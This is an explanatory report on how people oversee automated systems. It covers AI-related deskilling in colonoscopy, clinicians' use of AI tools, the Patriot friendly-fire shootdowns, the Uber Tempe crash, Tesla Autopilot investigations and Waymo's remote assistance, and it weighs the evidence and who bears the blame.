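In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps on a screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. AI systems draw a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

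Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether working with AI changes how doctors perform without it. Four Polish centres installed an AI system at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

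| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before, at about six per 100 examinations. Any additional adenomas the doctors missed were probably the less dangerous kind.

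The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and other conditions also changed. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. This may have changed the mix of patients as well as the workload, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

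Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

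Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The distinction matters to a hospital because a doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen can start again much faster than one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view of such a change, suggesting that doctors who rely on the boxes may put their effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't maintain the skills doctors need when the system is off or wrong. They recommended regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it.

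When the study came out, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, they and Yuichi Mori replied to the letters more cautiously, calling the work hypothesis-generating and saying that good clinical studies were needed to find out whether the effect was real.

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that did not find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

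| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent gain after its removal arose mostly because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, there was no clear change in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The figure in Poland was 0.69, and the Norwegian result makes a loss of that size unlikely, at least under Norwegian conditions.

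Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies might be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once the system is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with that explanation. The study covered three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors there also alternated, but their unassisted detection did not decline. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the Japanese group wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, population and method to support firm conclusions.

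On this evidence, experienced doctors may do worse on days without AI than they did before they started using it, but the effect isn't reliable. The Polish study would be more convincing if it had included centres that didn't install the system during the same three months.

### Better with the system, worse without it

After a hospital adopts a system, results can improve when doctors use it and worsen when they don't. A doctor who expects the system to draw boxes on the screen may search less of it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they watched colonoscopy with AI. While the system is on, it makes up for the narrower search and finds some adenomas the doctor would have missed anyway. When it is off, the doctor may still search less of the screen. Bainbridge's prediction of skill loss concerns performance with the system off, while most trials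 measure performance with it on.

Suppose a system raises doctors' adenoma detection rate by 5 percentage points when it is on, but once they are used to it, their rate when it is off falls to 6 points below what it was originally. The hospital will find more adenomas overall as long as doctors use the system in more than about 55% of examinations (6 ÷ 11). If they use it in 80%, the hospital's average detection rate rises by 2.8 points. On a day when the system fails, though, the doctors' detection rate will be 6 points lower than before the hospital bought it.

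In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Over the three months afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it, or 24.0% overall. A trial that began after the introduction would have compared only the two later rates and shown a benefit from AI, even though both were below the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has happened in published trials, in which the same doctors often worked in both groups. According to Zhou, 44 randomised trials found an average detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in those trials had got worse at working without AI, part of that 8-point difference would be a loss in the comparison group rather than a gain from the system.

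A trial can avoid this by assigning whole hospitals, so that doctors in the comparison group never use the system. The US Veterans Health Administration did so, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News. Forty-two facilities received devices and another 97 served as controls, with more than 334,000 colonoscopies in all. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the controls.

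That is a relative gain of about 5 points, and it can't come from deskilled doctors in the control group. It is smaller than the 8 points in the pooled trials, as Budzyń and colleagues would expect, but other factors, such as doctors leaving the device off, could also explain the difference. The figure covers all examinations at the 42 facilities, including those without AI, so if doctors did get worse at working alone, the gain from the device outweighed the loss. The study can't show whether such a loss occurred because it didn't record which examinations used the device. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, a quarter were worried about relying on it too much.

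The same uncertainty applies to breast screening. The Swedish results come from radiologists who had the system available, and don't show how well they would read without it after several years. By then, a programme that has cut its readings by 44% may also employ fewer radiologists, so an outage could leave it with too few readers, and those readers may be out of practice.

### How professionals handle output they can't check

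Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in a large US hospital to find out how they deal with results they can't explain. Their 2022 study covered three departments that used AI tools, one for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason. This made the radiologists less certain, and they had to decide what to do about it.

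All three departments officially used AI to support diagnosis, but only the lung radiologists regularly took its results into account in their final judgements. They put effort into working out how the tool's result related to what they themselves knew and saw, which the researchers call interrogation. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI contributed little to their decisions.

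Neither an accuracy test nor a randomised trial would have revealed that radiologists had stopped engaging with the tools, though a trial might have shown that the tools made little difference. The fieldwork explains how radiologists can come to disengage, but it covers only three departments in one hospital, so it can't show how common this is. It does suggest that a hospital needs to give radiologists time to examine their disagreements with the tools, because ignoring a tool is understandable if each disagreement adds several minutes and the schedule has no room for them.

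Hurricane forecasters who disagree with an AI model can compare it with other models, and they learn within days who was right. The US National Hurricane Center also publishes a written discussion with each forecast, so forecasters' reasons are often on record. In October 2025, the forecaster Philippe Papin predicted that Tropical Storm Melissa would rapidly strengthen into a Category 4 hurricane, relying partly on Google DeepMind's model. About 40 of the model's 50 scenarios showed the storm reaching Category 5, the highest. Papin mentioned this possibility but did not forecast it, because the storm's path was still uncertain.

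Melissa was a Category 5 hurricane when it struck Jamaica. The majority of the model's forecasts were right about its strength, but Papin had a sensible reason for caution. A storm's strength depends on how long it stays over warm water and whether it crosses mountains, so uncertainty about its path makes its strength harder to predict. The model was also in its first season and had little record in live forecasting.

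Forecasters may also depart from a model to keep the public forecast steady, as with Hurricane Lowell in 2026, so accuracy alone isn't a fair test of that choice. Still, the track errors from 2025 and 2026 suggest that departing from DeepMind's model did not usually improve track forecasts, though it may have improved forecasts of storm strength in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

Records from other kinds of work can also show how often overruling a system helps. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, helped by a risk score from a statistical tool. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, so researchers could see how staff responded to errors in real work, much as they would in an experiment with planted errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff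 were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff also hear what the caller alleges, which may have helped them recognise scores that didn't fit.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges in US bail hearings who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% improved on the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information that it lacked. An average over all the judges would not have shown that some of them outperformed the algorithm.

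## Accident and incident investigations

Studies of routine use show how often people and systems make mistakes when working together, but rarely what each was doing in the seconds before a mistake. Accident investigators can often reconstruct those seconds from recorded data, video and interviews. They can establish when the system detected a hazard, what it displayed, and whether an attentive operator would have had time to act.

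Nobody investigates the cases that went well, so accident reports are a poor guide to how often a system fails. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003. Two of them destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%, which matters to a crew deciding whether to trust a "hostile" label. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000. The batteries therefore shot down roughly one flight in 20,000, which is the relevant rate for a pilot deciding whether to take off. Neither figure shows how often a crew rightly held its fire.

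### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. Like the F-16's collision avoidance system, it is a narrow system that follows rules engineers wrote. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person approves. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

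On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

1. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft met them.
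2. The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have displayed.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They also had little to check the symbol against. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. If they had watched the screen more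 closely, they would have seen the same symbol and the same missing reply.

Commanders then added a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. On April 2, according to Hawley, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this order removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

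Accounts of this second case differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's 2007 report also describes a misclassified aircraft, while the false track appears in the 2017 account. If the 2017 account is right, better recognition of aircraft would not have helped, because the operators were looking at a track that wasn't an aircraft. In either case, the safeguard let a person prevent a launch, but that person could give up this power without realising it.

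The way the Army prepared its crews made such errors more likely. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but training consisted largely of routine drills and did not teach crews about this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed for situation awareness. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of deskilling. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in 1992, in an unpublished paper on the human side of automation.

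The same automatic operation also helped the Patriot do its main job. The Defense Science Board reports that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The board objected that the Army had designed the operating procedures for heavy missile attacks and then used them where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, and it recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a complex automated system reliably.

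In a later case, more human control would not have been enough. In December 2024, the crew of a US Navy ship mistook one of the Navy's own jets for a cruise missile and shot it down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

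### Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was sitting behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the car's data and video. The following timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

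| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle"; soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
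| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The system detected Herzberg early enough, but its design kept it from predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operating domain for the car included this street at night, and other safety drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing roads this way. The company had therefore approved the car for conditions that its software couldn't handle.

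Uber suppressed braking for one second in emergencies because the system raised false alarms, and an unnecessary sudden stop could be dangerous. The driver got no alert when this delay began. After it, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Otherwise, Uber relied on the driver to intervene. But the tablet beside the wheel showed only the route and the car's movement, so even a driver watching it would not have known that the system kept changing its classification of an object ahead.

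The car also had a simpler system that might have saved Herzberg. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but in an independent track test, the system also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

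The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, one glance down lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber had instructed its drivers to watch the road and keep their hands and feet close to the controls, and had trained them for pedestrians crossing unexpectedly.

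Uber had created conditions in which attention tends to lapse. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB found that the prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, which is close to the out-of-the-loop problem.

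### Tesla's driver assistance

Unlike Uber's driver, who was an employee on a test route, the people supervising Tesla's systems are car owners with no comparable training. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating why Teslas using Autopilot had crashed into emergency vehicles.

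The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that, in crashes with available video, the emergency scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of those cars gave no attention alert until the last minute, and four of them gave none at all.

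Eight seconds is at least twice as long as an attentive driver would have had in Tempe, so these drivers had enough time to react. The cars checked for hands on the wheel, which is the wrong measure of attention because a person can hold a wheel without looking at the road. InsideEVs describes how drivers of older Teslas could trigger the sensor by wedging an orange into the wheel.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It excluded about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were unclear. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA's closing summary describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and links foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. These totals don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous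 than ordinary driving, a comparison that would require the distance driven with it on similar roads.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its driver warnings. According to Quartz, NHTSA began examining in April 2024 whether the change had worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing and the agency's early tests had raised concerns.

Later investigations concern a more capable product, Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets under the driver's supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars with this system. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill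 and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. The federal records are heavily redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn.

When an automated car fails to stop for a red light, even an attentive driver has little time to intervene. Suppose the car approaches at 30 mph and would normally begin gentle braking (3 metres per second squared) about 30 metres before the line. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 13 metres. If the car doesn't slow down, the driver has the remaining 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to realise this and hit the brake. A driver who intervenes earlier will often interrupt a car that was about to stop anyway.

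### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis have no supervisor in the car who could become inattentive. Waymo, the leading US operator, reported that in 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 80% fewer causing any injury. An earlier paper by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

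The human benchmark comes from crashes reported to the police in the same areas, on similar roads and with similar types of vehicle. Waymo's researchers adjust it for where the taxis drive most and for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and without the second adjustment the 80% reduction would shrink to roughly 70%.

Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. That comparison would matter to a careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi, but the actual mix of drivers is more relevant to a city. A stronger objection is that deaths are too rare to compare over this distance. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, one or two deaths would be expected if humans had driven the same distance.

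People still help driverless cars from a distance. When a Waymo car's software can't determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a question to a remote worker, who can answer or suggest a path. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Remote help works when the car can stop and wait, but a remote worker can't prevent a collision one second away or help with a mistake the software hasn't detected. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

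Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The company said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused delays. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis, said it was looking into the incident. Waymo changed its software so that its cars would account for power cuts and need less confirmation.

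Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every four hours and each request takes a worker one minute. Ten remote workers can handle the four or so requests that arrive each minute. If 500 cars need help within a few minutes, the same ten workers need about 50 minutes to answer them all. Stopping to wait is a safe fallback for one car on a quiet street. When hundreds of cars do it together, they can obstruct fire engines and ambulances, a problem that testing cars one at a time would not have revealed.

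Tesla has gone further in removing the means of human intervention, since its Cybercabs have no steering wheel or pedals. A few began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met safety standards. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. NHTSA has not decided whether to grant the petition, and the file lists no crashes.

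### What would have prevented the failures

In every case, the system met something its designers had not prepared it to handle, but the cases differ in what a person could have done about it:

| Case | What the system mishandled | Time for a person to act | What might have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A friendly aircraft that met broad missile criteria | About a minute | A second identification code, or a delay in firing |
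| F/A-18 | A false track, in Hawley's account | Short | Semi-automatic mode |
| Uber | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 2 to 4 seconds | An attentive driver, or Volvo's braking |
| Tesla and emergency vehicles | An obstacle in the road | About 8 seconds on average | An attentive driver |
| San Francisco | Hundreds of dark traffic lights | Minutes | Fewer requests, or more remote staff |

The Patriot crew had far more time than the drivers but was in a worse position to catch the error. A driver who looks up can see a pedestrian or a fire engine without help from the car. The Patriot crew saw the sky only through the system's radar and symbols, so the extra time was of little use without a separate source of information. Measures that keep operators attentive, such as cameras that track their eyes, could therefore have helped the drivers but not the missile crew. A radiologist is in between,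 and can see the mammogram but perhaps not the pattern behind the system's score.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, attributes the Uber and Tesla deaths to perception systems that could not reason about context and to drivers who didn't realise the cars still needed their judgement. This explains those crashes reasonably well, but it describes current technology less well. Cummings expected that machine learning would be unable to handle ambiguous traffic situations for the foreseeable future, but driverless taxis now handle them every day, though they make some mistakes.

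Organisations contributed to all these failures, but an investigator can nearly always find an earlier decision to criticise, so it is more informative to ask whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left Volvo's braking system on. She might also have survived if Uber had kept a second person in the car, since a colleague might have objected to the television show. Uber was careless in not carrying out its own drug tests, but the NTSB found no sign that drugs impaired the driver, so better testing would probably not have saved Herzberg.

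### Whether the nearest person gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

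The Uber case partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the following year charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, whose job is to prevent accidents, not assign blame, found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety practices contributed.

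*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether Vasquez, or anyone, could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have stopped the car in the 0.2 seconds after the alert. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road rather than wait for an alert, and watching it would have allowed several seconds to respond. Watching television instead was a serious neglect of a clear duty, even if automation made it more tempting.

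In the Patriot cases, the operators did not take all the blame. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Britain's defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the interception after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Having followed their training gives them a much better defence than Vasquez had.

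A court can also divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury held a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Elish's argument is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't determine who is at fault in a particular case. An operator can be at fault for neglecting a task that the organisation should have known people would neglect. Punishing the operator does little to help the next one, who will face the same long, uneventful drives. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and notify a supervisor if the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.
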